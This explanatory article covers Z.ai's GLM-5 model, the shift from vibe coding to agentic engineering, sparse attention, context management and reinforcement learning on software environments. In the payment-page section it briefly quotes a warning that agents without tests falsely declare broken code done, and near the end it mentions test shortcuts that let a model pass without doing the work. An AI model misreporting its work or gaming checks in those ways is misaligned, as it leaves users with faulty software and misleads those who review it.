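# GLM-5 and the shift from vibe coding to agentic engineering

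## GLM-5 and what Z.ai meant by agentic engineering

GLM-5 is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, mainly for programming and other computer work that takes many steps. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Z.ai presented GLM-5 as a move "from vibe coding to agentic engineering". Vibe coding means describing the software you want in plain language and accepting an AI model's code with little review. In agentic engineering, AI agents plan, write, run and correct the code over many steps. Programmers and AI companies disagree about how closely a person should supervise those agents, and what GLM-5 would have to do to fit Z.ai's description depends on the answer.

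Z.ai put GLM-5's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 11 February, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The weights carry the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use, as long as copies include the licence text. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) dates the official launch to 12 February. Z.ai issued a press release, *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI*, on 15 February, and the GLM-5 Team published its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), on 17 February. Z.ai has since released several updates, beginning with GLM-5.1 in the spring.

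Z.ai started in Beijing in 2019 as a spin-out of Tsinghua University, and the technical report still lists both names. Until 2025 it went by Zhipu AI outside China, and many news stories still use that name. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM 5* counts it among China's "AI tigers", a group of start-ups competing with American laboratories. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, a month before GLM-5 came out. The US government had put the company on its Entity List a year earlier, which cuts it off from the best American chips. The GLM-5 Team accordingly describes work to run the model on seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend.

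GLM stands for General Language Model. GLM-4.5 appeared in July 2025, GLM-4.6 in September and GLM-4.7 in December, all roughly the same size. GLM-5 is about twice as big, with 744 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) compared with 355 billion for GLM-4.5. Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens of text, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. On the day of release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported in *GLM-5* (2026) that the download was 1.51 terabytes, compared with 717 gigabytes for GLM-4.7. Z.ai nearly always measures GLM-5 against GLM-4.7, but the size of the model, the amount of data and the method of training all changed between the two, so a better score alone doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

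### The working vocabulary

Most of GLM-5's parameters, like those of its predecessors, are in a mixture of experts, a set of smaller sub-networks called experts. Each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, passes through only a few of them. GLM-5 has 256 experts and uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, or roughly 5%, for any one token. GLM-4.5 used 32 billion of 355 billion, or 9%. So the total more than doubled, while the number of active parameters, which largely determines the computation for each token, grew by only a quarter. A machine that runs GLM-5 still has to hold all the experts in memory, because the next token may pass through any of them.

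A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can consider at once. GLM-5 has a window of about 200,000 tokens, up from 128,000 in GLM-4.5. Programming tasks reach the limit sooner than one might expect from these sizes, because the window has to hold the source files, the instructions, the output of every command and the model's own reasoning so far.

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, whereas a chatbot stops after answering. The agent calls a tool, such as a search through the project's files or a command that runs the tests, reads the result and decides on the next step. The tools come from a harness, the program around the model that also gives it files and memory. Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, is a harness, and so is the open-source OpenHands. The same model can perform quite differently in different harnesses. The GLM-5 Team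 reports that GLM-4.7 solved 41.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents working at a command line, in a harness called Terminus-2 and 32.8% in Claude Code.

Agents need these loops for long-horizon tasks, which have many steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that picks a poor database layout early on may have to work around it many steps later. One way to make a model better at such tasks is reinforcement learning. The model tries a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is the record of one complete attempt, and an environment is the prepared task with its files, tools and check. Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments from real software problems to train GLM-5.

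Results are often given as Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and improvements as either percentage points or relative gains. On the backend tasks (the server side of software, which users do not see) in Z.ai's internal test suite, CC-Bench-V2, the GLM-5 Team reports a Pass@1 of 19.6% for GLM-4.7 and 25.8% for GLM-5. That is a rise of 6.2 percentage points, or a relative gain of 32%. A reader who sees only the relative gain could miss that GLM-5 still failed about three in four of these tasks.

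### Where the two terms came from

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. The idea was to give in to the vibes and "forget that the code even exists", as *Agentic Coding* quotes the post. A year later, the software engineer Addy Osmani complained that people were using the term for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined professional work. In *Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) returned to the narrow sense, in which a person prompts the model, accepts every change without reading it, and pastes any error message back.

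Osmani accepts vibe coding for prototypes, single-user scripts and learning. It becomes a problem when someone has to modify the program, secure it or make it serve more people, and nobody understands the code.

In an anniversary post on 4 February 2026, which TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* reproduces, Karpathy called the original a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet". Many people had since looked for a name to distinguish serious work from vibe coding, and humancoder's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* quotes Karpathy's preference: "personally my current favourite 'agentic engineering'". The post, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) also reproduces, says the work is "agentic" because programmers now leave 99% of writing code directly to agents, and their own part is "orchestrating agents who do and acting as oversight".

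It is doubtful that Karpathy invented the term. *What is agentic engineering?*, an IBM explainer (Gutowska, 2026), credits him with coining it. But "my current favourite" sounds more like a choice among names already in use, and Osmani, writing on the day of the post, says only that Karpathy "suggested" it. Osmani also recalls an earlier candidate, Willison's "vibe engineering", but rejects it because "vibe" signals casualness, and a chief technology officer would worry to hear that the payment system was being vibe engineered. It seems safest to say that the phrase caught on in February 2026 with Karpathy's help, and to leave open who used it first.

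Z.ai took up the term quickly. When Willison linked to GLM-5 on 11 February, one week after Karpathy's post, the announcement was already titled "From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering". A model of this size takes far longer than a week to train, so Z.ai probably added the label late, to a model it had already designed for long tasks. Willison found it interesting that Z.ai took a position on what to call "professional software engineers building with LLMs" (large language models), and mentioned Karpathy and Osmani as the most notable users of the term so far. By March Willison (2026) was writing under the heading "Agentic Engineering Patterns".

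Z.ai defined the term somewhat differently from Willison, whose gloss is about professional engineers. The GLM-5 Team's definition, which opens the fourth section of its report, does not mention them. It describes vibe coding as a person asking a model for code. In agentic engineering, "AI agents write the code themselves" and also do the planning and repeated revision. The section then goes straight to reinforcement learning and building environments.

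Much of this wording also appears in *The guy who coined 'vibe-coding' says the next big thing* (2026), a news story about Karpathy from the same month. It sums up the distinction in almost the same two sentences, saying that in vibe coding humans prompt AI to write code, and in agentic engineering AI agents write the code themselves. It is unclear which borrowed from the other, but this short version omits half of what Karpathy wrote, because it keeps the agents and leaves out the person "acting as oversight".

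Z.ai's usage is closer to an older academic distinction. *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding*, a 2025 review by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, separates the two practices by how much the software does without a person. In vibe coding, the developer prompts, looks at the result, and prompts again. In agentic coding, the developer gives a goal to agents that plan, execute, test and iterate with minimal human intervention. The review therefore places the human in the loop in vibe coding. Osmani uses "in the loop" for agentic engineering, where an engineer checks the work, and describes vibe coding as the practice with nobody checking. Both descriptions are fair, because a vibe coder is constantly present but hardly ever reviews the code. They lead to different ideas of progress, though. A more independent model would solve the problem if vibe coding's weakness is that a person must keep prompting,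 but it could make things worse if the weakness is that nobody understands the code.

### One payment page, three ways

A vibe coder who needs a card payment page for a small online shop types a request, runs whatever the model returns and tries a purchase. If an error comes up, the coder pastes it back and asks again. The coder stops once a trial purchase goes through, without anyone having read the code that handles card details.

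Under Z.ai's definition, the person may do even less. The shop owner states the goal. The agent searches the existing code for how the shop stores its orders, then plans and writes the form, the server code and the link to a payment company. It runs the tests, reads the failures and fixes the code until the tests pass. Z.ai describes its aim on its documentation page, also called *GLM-5*, as "input from a single sentence to complete deliverables".

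Osmani would have the person write a short design before the agent starts work. The design settles which payment company to use, what the customer sees when the bank declines a card, and what happens if a customer clicks "Pay" twice. The person then splits the design into well-defined tasks, gives them to the agent, and reviews the resulting code as strictly as a colleague's. Osmani's rule for this stage is "If you can't explain what a module does, it doesn't go in." After the launch, the same person monitors the page and is responsible if it fails.

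An agent that works until the tests pass will fix a double charge caused by a double click if one of the tests checks for it. If nobody wrote that test, and the agent doesn't think of it either, everything passes and some customers pay twice. Osmani regards testing as the biggest single difference between agentic engineering and vibe coding, and warns that without tests an agent will "cheerfully declare 'done' on broken code". A very capable agent might well raise the double click problem while planning. Z.ai's definition relies on the agent to do this, while Osmani's makes a person responsible for it.

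Gutowska's IBM explainer defines agentic engineering more strictly, as using engineering expertise to orchestrate and oversee agents, which it treats as a tool "rather than the force building the entire codebase end-to-end". Z.ai, however, advertises end-to-end work. By Gutowska's definition, a shop owner who got a flawless payment page from a one-sentence prompt would not have done agentic engineering.

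Karpathy, like Z.ai, expects agents to write nearly all the code, and Z.ai still allows for "minimal" human intervention. Z.ai and the practitioners differ over what "agentic engineering" describes. Karpathy, Osmani and Gutowska use the term for a way of working, whereas Z.ai uses it for an ability of the model, with little regard to the user's skill. In the practitioners' sense, a careful engineer could do agentic engineering with a mediocre model by catching more of its mistakes. Osmani even expects it to favour senior engineers, who know what good code looks like and can correct an agent's output, while juniors who lean on AI too early may never learn to debug. In a later talk, summarised in jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy argued that human understanding is the remaining bottleneck.

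Agentic engineering in Z.ai's sense is far easier to test than in Osmani's. A researcher can give a model a set of tasks, leave it alone and count the successes. Testing Osmani's sense would require comparing teams of engineers and following their software for months, and Osmani concedes that the field still needs systematic ways to measure whether such workflows produce reliable software. The benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in the *GLM-5* report score the model's own work, not how well an engineer supervises it. They can therefore support a claim about what GLM-5 does alone, but they provide little evidence about whether a professional could safely take responsibility for the result.

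### What Z.ai claimed

Z.ai's broadest claim is that GLM-5 builds complete systems. *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI* describes models moving past code snippets and interface prototypes to "complex, end-to-end tasks", and Z.ai's documentation describes GLM-5 as advancing from "writing code" to "building entire projects". Evidence for this would have to come from whole projects that start up, run and meet all their requirements. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark of the time, tests a smaller task, repairing an existing program. The GLM-5 Team likewise writes that the model's abilities go far beyond "traditional static benchmarks like SWE-bench". A high score on SWE-bench Verified therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can build entire projects.

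Z.ai also claims that GLM-5 can keep working on long tasks. The documentation describes long-range planning, backend restructuring and deep debugging with little human help, and defines a capable agent as one that can "resolve multi-step dependencies without losing coherence". As evidence, Z.ai offers results from its own chains of programming tasks in CC-Bench-V2 and from Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. GLM-5 ended that year with $4,432, the most of any open model in the comparison. Vending-Bench 2 tests whether a model can stick to a plan, but it involves no software project, so GLM-5's result is only indirect evidence that it can do agentic engineering.

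Z.ai's claims about how GLM-5 compares with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, vary in strength. A heading in the documentation puts GLM-5's coding performance "on par" with Opus 4.5, while the overview on the same page describes it as "approaching" that model. The technical report calls the two "comparable" on average over eight public benchmarks. It makes a weaker claim about CC-Bench-V2, Z.ai's internal suite, where GLM-5 is "narrowing the gap", and that suite is closer to whole software projects than the public benchmarks are. An article on Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, points out that Z.ai did not compare its model with Anthropic's more recent Opus 4.6 or with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

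The GLM-5 Team reports an average improvement of "about 20%" over GLM-4.7 on the same eight benchmarks, but doesn't specify alongside that figure whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. It can hardly be in points for all eight, because one of the results is the vending-machine balance, in dollars. That balance rose 86%, from $2,377 to $4,432, while the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 73.8% to 77.8%, a relative gain of about 5%. The Hugging Face article gives an improvement of 26% for frontend tasks, which involve the part of a program that users see and click on, in Z.ai's internal suite. The documentation describes "substantial gains" but gives no percentage.

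## Sparse attention and context management for long tasks

An agent that works on a program for hours fills its context window with text, which the model draws on through a mechanism called attention. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, weights the earlier tokens by relevance, and blends their contents in proportion to those weights. The 100,000th token therefore needs about 100,000 comparisons, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work. This growth is written as O(L²), where L is the number of tokens.

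A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128,000² ÷ 2, or about 8.2 billion, comparisons in each of GLM-5's nearly 80 layers. GLM-5 uses multi-latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by compressing the record the model keeps of each earlier token, but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. To reduce that number, Z.ai adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), a method from another Chinese company. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DSA was added to an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

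### How DSA selects 2,048 tokens

DSA puts a small extra component, the "lightning indexer", in front of the main attention. The indexer makes a cheap estimate of which earlier tokens matter. In GLM-5 it computes 32 query vectors for the current token t, each a list of 128 numbers, and a weight for each query. Every earlier token s has one key vector, also of 128 numbers. The score of s is then:

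I(t,s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · ReLU(qⱼ(t) · k(s))

The indexer takes the dot product of each of its 32 queries with the key, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. It then uses ReLU to set negative results to zero, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds them up.

DSA ranks the earlier tokens by score and keeps the top 2,048. The main attention runs on those alone, and the next token gets a fresh selection. An agent about to call a function that it read 90,000 tokens ago can therefore still retrieve the definition, provided the indexer scores it highly enough. Since any token might become useful later, the model has to keep a record of all of them, so DSA saves computation but not memory. (In reinforcement learning, the step that picks the top 2,048 must also give the same answer every time, or training soon breaks down.)

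For the last token of a 128,000-token text, the main attention makes 2,048 comparisons instead of 128,000, or 1.6% as many. Over the whole text, it makes about 260 million comparisons instead of 8.2 billion, or about 3.2% as many. The overall reduction is smaller because early tokens have few predecessors.

### Why the saving is only 1.5 to 2 times

The *GLM-5* report says that sparse attention actually reduces attention computation by roughly 1.5 to 2 times for long sequences, and that GLM-5 can handle 128,000 tokens at half the GPU cost. The saving is limited largely because the indexer still has to score every earlier token to find the best 2,048. According to *ADIndex* (2026), the indexer's work is still quadratic when the model reads a prompt, and it grows in proportion to the context length for each token the model then writes. For a 128,000-token prompt, the indexer still makes about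 8.2 billion comparisons, though each one takes less computation than in full attention.

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong et al., 2026) puts the indexer's compute at about a tenth of the main attention's, since it has fewer heads (parallel sets of comparisons) and uses low-precision arithmetic. A tenth of the original compute for the indexer, plus a thirty-first for the selected tokens, would reduce attention's total by a factor of seven or eight. Z.ai doesn't break down its figure, so the rest of the gap is harder to explain. Collecting 2,048 scattered records is probably less efficient for a chip than reading records in order. If "GPU cost" covers the whole model, it also includes the experts and other components, whose compute is unchanged.

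Timings confirm that the indexer takes up much of the running time on long prompts. Bai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Z.ai removed three quarters of the indexers from a DSA model with 30 billion parameters, and the time to read a 200,000-token prompt fell from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. That saving of 8.8 seconds implies that all the indexers together took nearly 12 seconds, or about 60% of the original time. The same calculation at 120,000 tokens gives about 45%. On GLM-5 itself, the change made both reading and writing at least 1.3 times faster beyond 100,000 tokens, which implies that the indexers had taken up at least 30% of the time.

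A model can do without most of its indexers because neighbouring layers choose largely the same tokens. Bai and colleagues found an overlap of 70% to 100%, and let each layer without an indexer reuse the selection from the nearest earlier layer that has one. When every fourth layer of GLM-5 kept its indexer, the average score on five long-context tests fell from 78.4 to 72.7, but a search for the best layers to keep brought it back to 78.0. Z.ai later built this kind of sharing into GLM-5.2, which has a context window of one million tokens. *LongStraw* (2026) reports that 21 of the model's layers compute a selection and 57 reuse one. DeepSeek has also changed its design. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash selects only 512 entries in 21 of its layers, and in another 20 it reads a memory compressed 128 to 1.

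### Converting a finished model

Z.ai first trained GLM-5 with full attention, then converted it to sparse attention in two stages that follow DeepSeek's recipe. The first stage is a 1,000-step warm-up that trains only the indexer and freezes the rest of the model. The main attention still runs on every token, and training adjusts the indexer's scores to resemble the resulting attention weights. Each step used 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens, for a total of about 2.8 billion tokens, compared with 2.1 billion for DeepSeek.

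The second stage switches on the selection and trains the entire model, so the main attention learns to work with 2,048 tokens at a time. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens for this stage, while Z.ai used only 20 billion, less than a thousandth of GLM-5's total training data. The GLM-5 Team says this was enough for the converted model to match the original model. It also fine-tuned both models on the same data, and they tied on training loss and on benchmarks.

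### Sliding windows and linear attention

Z.ai also tested kinds of attention that need less computation on an older model with 9 billion parameters. The simplest is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the 4,096 tokens before it. One version alternated windowed layers with full-attention layers, while another used a search to choose which half of the layers kept full attention. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of attending to individual earlier tokens, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. SimpleGDN, Z.ai's own variant, reuses more of the original model's weights.

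The team trained each version on another 190 billion tokens, with full attention still in half the layers. These are the scores at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks, and RepoQA, which tests the understanding of long code:

| Attention in the 9-billion-parameter model | RULER | RepoQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full attention in every layer | 75.28 | 65.83 |
| Sliding window in alternate layers | 44.93 | 39.33 |
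| Sliding window in layers chosen by search | 69.59 | 51.17 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.00 | 56.17 |
| SimpleGDN | 67.03 | 58.50 |

Unsurprisingly, alternating windows did badly, since half the layers had no direct access to anything more than 4,096 tokens back. The search recovered most of the loss on RULER but much less on RepoQA, which tests finding the right piece of code and is therefore closer to what a programming agent does. SimpleGDN was the best replacement on RepoQA but still scored 7.33 points below full attention. It beat full attention 81.84 to 77.36 on HELMET-ICL, which tests how well a model learns from examples in its prompt.

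These results are good evidence against the alternatives, but Z.ai did not run DSA on the same model. It tested DSA on GLM-4.7-Flash, a newer model with 30 billion parameters, and reported only RULER, where the converted model lost 0.35 points at 128,000 tokens. The 9-billion-parameter versions had trained on texts of 64,000 tokens, so their scores at 128,000 partly measure how well they handle texts longer than those they trained on. At 64,000 tokens, the searched sliding window was only 1.63 points behind full attention on RULER. DSA still looks better, though its advantage seems smaller than the largest gaps.

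### Is DSA "lossless by construction"?

DSA can select any token at any distance, whereas a sliding window puts distant tokens permanently out of a layer's reach and a running summary loses detail about them. The *GLM-5* report calls DSA "lossless by construction", on the grounds that the indexer does not discard any long-range dependencies. This is true only in a limited sense, because at each step a layer's main attention ignores every token outside the 2,048 selected, including any that are relevant.

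Z.ai's warm-up experiment on GLM-4.7-Flash is the most direct test of sparse attention, because it introduced token selection while the main model's weights stayed frozen. The model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.21 to 71.35. At 32,000 tokens it fell from 92.96 to 90.09, although Z.ai describes shorter contexts as "virtually unaffected". The selection therefore did lose information, but the model learned to compensate when all of its weights were trained on 150 billion more tokens, which closed nearly all of the gap.

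That second stage used 7.5 times as much data as the 20 billion tokens Z.ai used to convert GLM-5, so the small model's recovery is weak evidence on whether 20 billion was enough. The direct evidence is a comparison of the two GLM-5 base models on four tests at 128,000 tokens. Both scored 100 on one test of finding planted facts, and the DSA model scored slightly higher on another, 97.0 to 95.5. DSA raised the score from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD, where each question is about a passage, but lowered it from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from more than one document.

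The fall on HotpotQA is thin evidence that selection hurts when a model must combine scattered facts, because it is one result without an error margin. Such a weakness would be worrying in a programming agent. The rise on SQuAD is larger than the fall on HotpotQA and also has no obvious explanation beyond noise or the extra training. "No clear overall loss after retraining" would be a fairer description than "lossless". Outside tests of DeepSeek's model support this description. DeepSeek-AI cites an independent long-context benchmark on which the first DSA version scored four points higher than its predecessor, which used full attention.

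### Training on longer texts

Before the conversion, Z.ai lengthened GLM-5's context window in three stages. The model trained on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000, then on 500 billion tokens at 128,000, and finally on 50 billion at 200,000. Increasing the length in stages kept most of the training at lengths where full attention still takes a manageable amount of compute.

A long context window helps little if the training texts contain no connections between distant passages. Z.ai therefore combined files from the same software project with problem reports, the code changes that fixed those problems and other relevant files. This produced about 10 million pairs of problems and proposed fixes, and about 160 billion unique tokens after filtering. Z.ai also used books, papers, synthetic documents with long-range connections and synthetic records of agents at work. It increased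 the share of long documents and agent records in the later stages of training.

The GLM-5 Team reports that the last stage improved results even on texts shorter than 128,000 tokens, but gives no scores for this. The team also added a small amount of data modelled on MRCR, an OpenAI test of recall in long conversations. This data may well improve recall in general, but it makes a good MRCR score weaker evidence of general recall.

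### Interleaved, preserved and turn-level thinking

Much of the text in an agent's context window is the model's own reasoning, which Z.ai calls thinking. GLM-5 has three features for managing it. With interleaved thinking, the model reasons before each response and each tool call, so it can interpret one result before deciding on the next action. Preserved thinking keeps that reasoning in the context when the user sends another message. Turn-level thinking lets the user or the harness turn reasoning off for simple requests and on for hard ones.

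Suppose an online shop's payment page has charged a customer twice, and a developer asks an agent to find out why. The agent opens the payment code and considers two explanations: the customer's browser sent the request twice, or the payment company repeated it after a delay. It reads the server log and rules out the second explanation. It then gives each order a unique number, so the server ignores a repeated request, and runs the tests. So far the agent has read 20,000 tokens of code and logs and written 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

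Now the developer asks for the same protection on refunds. Preserved thinking keeps the model's explanation of the fault and its reasons for the fix in context. Without them, the model would still have the code and the log, but it might use much of the 4,000 tokens working out the same conclusions again, or choose a fix that doesn't match the first. If the developer next asks for a new label on a button, turn-level thinking lets the agent skip the reasoning for that request.

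A second saving is possible because a provider can store its computations for the opening part of a request and reuse them as long as that part stays identical. Removing old reasoning changes the text from that point on, so the server has to reprocess the code and logs that follow. This is why Z.ai's documentation page *Thinking Mode* tells developers to send back the reasoning complete, unedited and in the original order. The page promises token savings but gives no figures, and preserved reasoning also takes up space in the window.

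DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning while tool results come in but discards it when the user sends a new message. Some harnesses pass tool results to the model as user messages, so it loses its reasoning after every tool call. GLM-5 can also lose its reasoning, because preserved thinking is on by default in Z.ai's subscription service for programmers but off in its standard API, where developers have to know to enable it. Z.ai did not turn it on everywhere until GLM-5.4.

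All three features predate GLM-5. The model card for *GLM-4.7* describes them, and an earlier version of *Thinking Mode* dates interleaved thinking to GLM-4.5. GLM-5 may have learned to use them better, but their presence alone can't explain its improvement over GLM-4.7.

### Clearing out old tool results

A model may use text poorly even when it fits in the context window. The GLM-5 Team found that accuracy on web search tasks fell substantially in very long contexts, such as those beyond 100,000 tokens, which is half of GLM-5's window. In these tasks, an agent opens many pages, most of them useless. Context management means removing some of that material while the agent works.

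Z.ai's first method is folding. The agent works in rounds, each consisting of some reasoning, an action such as a search, and the result. The harness keeps the results of the five most recent rounds and replaces each older one with the sentence "Tool result is omitted to save tokens." The older reasoning and actions stay, which keeps a record of what the agent tried and concluded. The second method applies if the context still grows past 32,000 tokens. The harness then deletes the entire history of tool calls, and the agent starts again from the question, folding as before. Z.ai chose this threshold by trying different values, but doesn't specify on which tasks.

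Z.ai measured the effect on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. GLM-5 scored 55.3% with no context management, 62.0% with folding, and 75.9% with folding and restarts. (The report labels both of the first two scores "w/o" folding, but its sentence makes sense only if the second is with folding.) The weights were the same in all three cases, so changing the harness raised the score by 20.6 percentage points. That is about twice GLM-5's 10-point lead over GLM-4.7 in the main results table, where the two models score 62.0% and 52.0% without context management.

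The word "without" in that table is misleading, because GLM-5's score of 62.0% already involved some context management. The report's appendix and the model card, *GLM-5*, both explain that the model kept details from only the five most recent rounds. The table gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 51.4%, the same figure that DeepSeek-AI published for its model with no context management. GLM-5's lead appears to be 10.6 points, but it would be 3.9 points if the table used GLM-5's own score without context management, 55.3%.

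The *GLM-5* report also gives two accounts of the method behind the 75.9%. In the section on search agents, the score comes from folding combined with restarts. In the evaluation section and appendix, it comes from "discard-all", the restart method on its own, which is described as the same strategy that DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 used. These can't both be right, because the first section also reports that the combination beat discard-all at every computing budget. The combination seems more likely, since that account is more detailed and leads directly to the figure. In that case GLM-5 had a better method than its rivals, and its narrow lead over Kimi K2.5, which scored 74.9%, might disappear if both used the same one. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, because its score with context management is 57.8% in the report and 67.8% on the model card.

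Discard-all is crude but works surprisingly well. DeepSeek-AI applied it when the context reached 80% of a 128,000-token window, and its BrowseComp score rose from 51.4% to 67.6%. Summarizing the old material before restarting raised the score to only 60.2%. A restart lets the agent try the question again without its earlier mistakes in context, which may help more than a record of the search when the question has one short answer.

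GLM-5's best BrowseComp score is poor evidence for its long context window, because the agent restarted at 32,000 tokens and so hardly ever used more than about a sixth of the window. It is also unclear whether the method would work for programming, since Z.ai reports these gains only for web search. A programming agent that restarted would still have its edited files on disk, but it would lose its reasons for the edits, which preserved thinking is meant to keep.

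## Training on real software tasks with reinforcement learning

Context management keeps useful text available to an agent, but the agent must also be able to use it. Z.ai trained GLM-5 to do this in several stages. The early stages used existing text and recorded examples, while in the later ones the model mostly attempted tasks and Z.ai scored the results.

### The order of training

In base training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. About 1.5 trillion of GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens came from longer texts used to extend its context window. These included the 10 million pairs of problems and fixes, which Z.ai took from GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects. Each pair links an issue (a bug report or feature request) to a pull request (a proposed change to the code). If each pair appeared once, the pairs' 160 billion tokens make up 0.6%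 of the training text and about a tenth of the longer texts. GLM-5 had therefore trained on many bugs along with their fixes before it attempted any fixes itself.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. Z.ai used examples of chat, reasoning, programming and agent work, up to 202,752 tokens long. To get the programming examples, it ran agents in many environments and selected high-quality recordings of their work. Some recordings contained mistakes, which Z.ai left in the text but masked from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For example, if an agent edits the wrong file, sees a test fail, then undoes the edit and finds the right file, masking the wrong edit lets GLM-5 learn the recovery without being trained to make the mistake. The wrong edit stays in the text because the recovery wouldn't make sense without it.

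Three stages of reinforcement learning followed. The first, reasoning RL, covered mathematics, science, programming problems and questions that require tools. For mathematics and science, Z.ai chose problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could. The second stage, agentic RL, used long software and search tasks. The third, general RL, dealt with factual accuracy, tone, and writing and translation quality. Fixed rules and two kinds of judging model scored the answers. Z.ai also used answers written by people, because it found that models trained only on model-written answers become verbose and formulaic.

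Training on one skill can weaken another, so Z.ai ended training with a distillation stage to restore lost skills. GLM-5 generated answers, and saved copies of the model from earlier stages acted as teachers. For each token, the training signal was the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to GLM-5's. A positive signal makes the token more likely, and a negative signal makes it less likely. With invented numbers, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and GLM-5 gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2, or about +0.69. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the signal is about −1.39. The *GLM-5* report names reasoning RL and general RL as sources of the skills to be recovered but leaves out agentic RL, so it is unclear whether any of the teachers was saved at the end of the agentic stage.

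### How an issue becomes an environment

Open-source projects often provide the automatic check that reinforcement learning needs, because developers who fix a bug tend to add tests for it in the same pull request. Z.ai collected issues with their fixes and used rules and a language model to filter out poor descriptions. It then sorted the tasks into bug fixes, new features, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and other work.

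A pipeline based on RepoLaunch, an existing framework, turns each pair into an environment. It determines how to install the project, builds a container (an isolated system with everything the project needs) and generates the commands that run the tests. Since projects print their test results in different formats, a language model writes a small program to read them. The pipeline can then identify two groups of tests. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they show whether an agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-Pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent has broken anything else.

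Z.ai has more than 10,000 environments, drawn from thousands of projects in nine languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby. Another passage in the report seems to include terminal tasks in the 10,000. There is roughly one environment for every thousand issue pairs in base training. Environments are harder to produce because the old project still has to install and run, whereas base training needs only the text.

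### One bug, from issue to reward

Suppose a club uses a small program to export its member list to a spreadsheet. A user reports that "names with a comma spill into two columns". The developer fixes the export and adds two tests, one for a name with a comma and one for a name with quotation marks. The project now has 40 tests. The old code passes 38 of them and the fixed code passes all 40, so the environment has two Fail-to-Pass tests and 38 Pass-to-Pass tests.

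An agent starts with the old code and the text of the issue. It finds the export function, sees that it joins the fields with commas, and puts quotation marks around each name. The 38 old tests still pass, so the agent stops. The new comma test passes too, but the other new test fails because the quotation marks around a nickname now end the field too early. If the reward requires all 40 tests to pass, this attempt gets a reward of 0. In another attempt, the agent uses a standard library for spreadsheet files, which handles both cases, and gets a reward of 1.

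The issue mentioned only commas, so the second test was arguably unfair to the first agent. Z.ai tries to prevent this by adding the necessary requirements to the task description, so that a correct solution passes the tests.

The training method compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

Âᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x)

Here x is the task and yᵢ is one attempt. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing ones less likely. It uses only the tokens that the model wrote and ignores the output of commands. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why the difficulty of the tasks matters. (The first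 formula in the report's section on agentic RL just averages these differences, so as printed it always equals zero. A later formula includes the missing probability term.)

This reward is crude for long attempts, because a failed attempt may contain 50 sensible steps and one bad one, and all of them count as part of the failure. It also covers only what the tests check, so a fault like the online shop's double charge lowers the reward only if a test detects it.

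The tasks are also similar in form to those in SWE-bench Verified, which come from GitHub issues too. Practice on 10,000 similar tasks should help on that benchmark, but it is less clear how much it helps a model design a new system with no existing code or tests. Z.ai seems to have broadened the training later. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* lists large-scale implementation and automated research among the training scenarios for GLM-5.2.

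### Terminal and search tasks

Z.ai used two pipelines in which AI agents wrote command-line tasks. In the first, a language model brainstorms variations on real examples of software and terminal work, and a construction agent turns each idea into a description, a container and a set of tests. A second agent then looks for containers that fail to build, tests that don't match the description, and shortcuts that would let a model pass without doing the work. This pipeline produced thousands of environments, and more than 90% of the containers built correctly.

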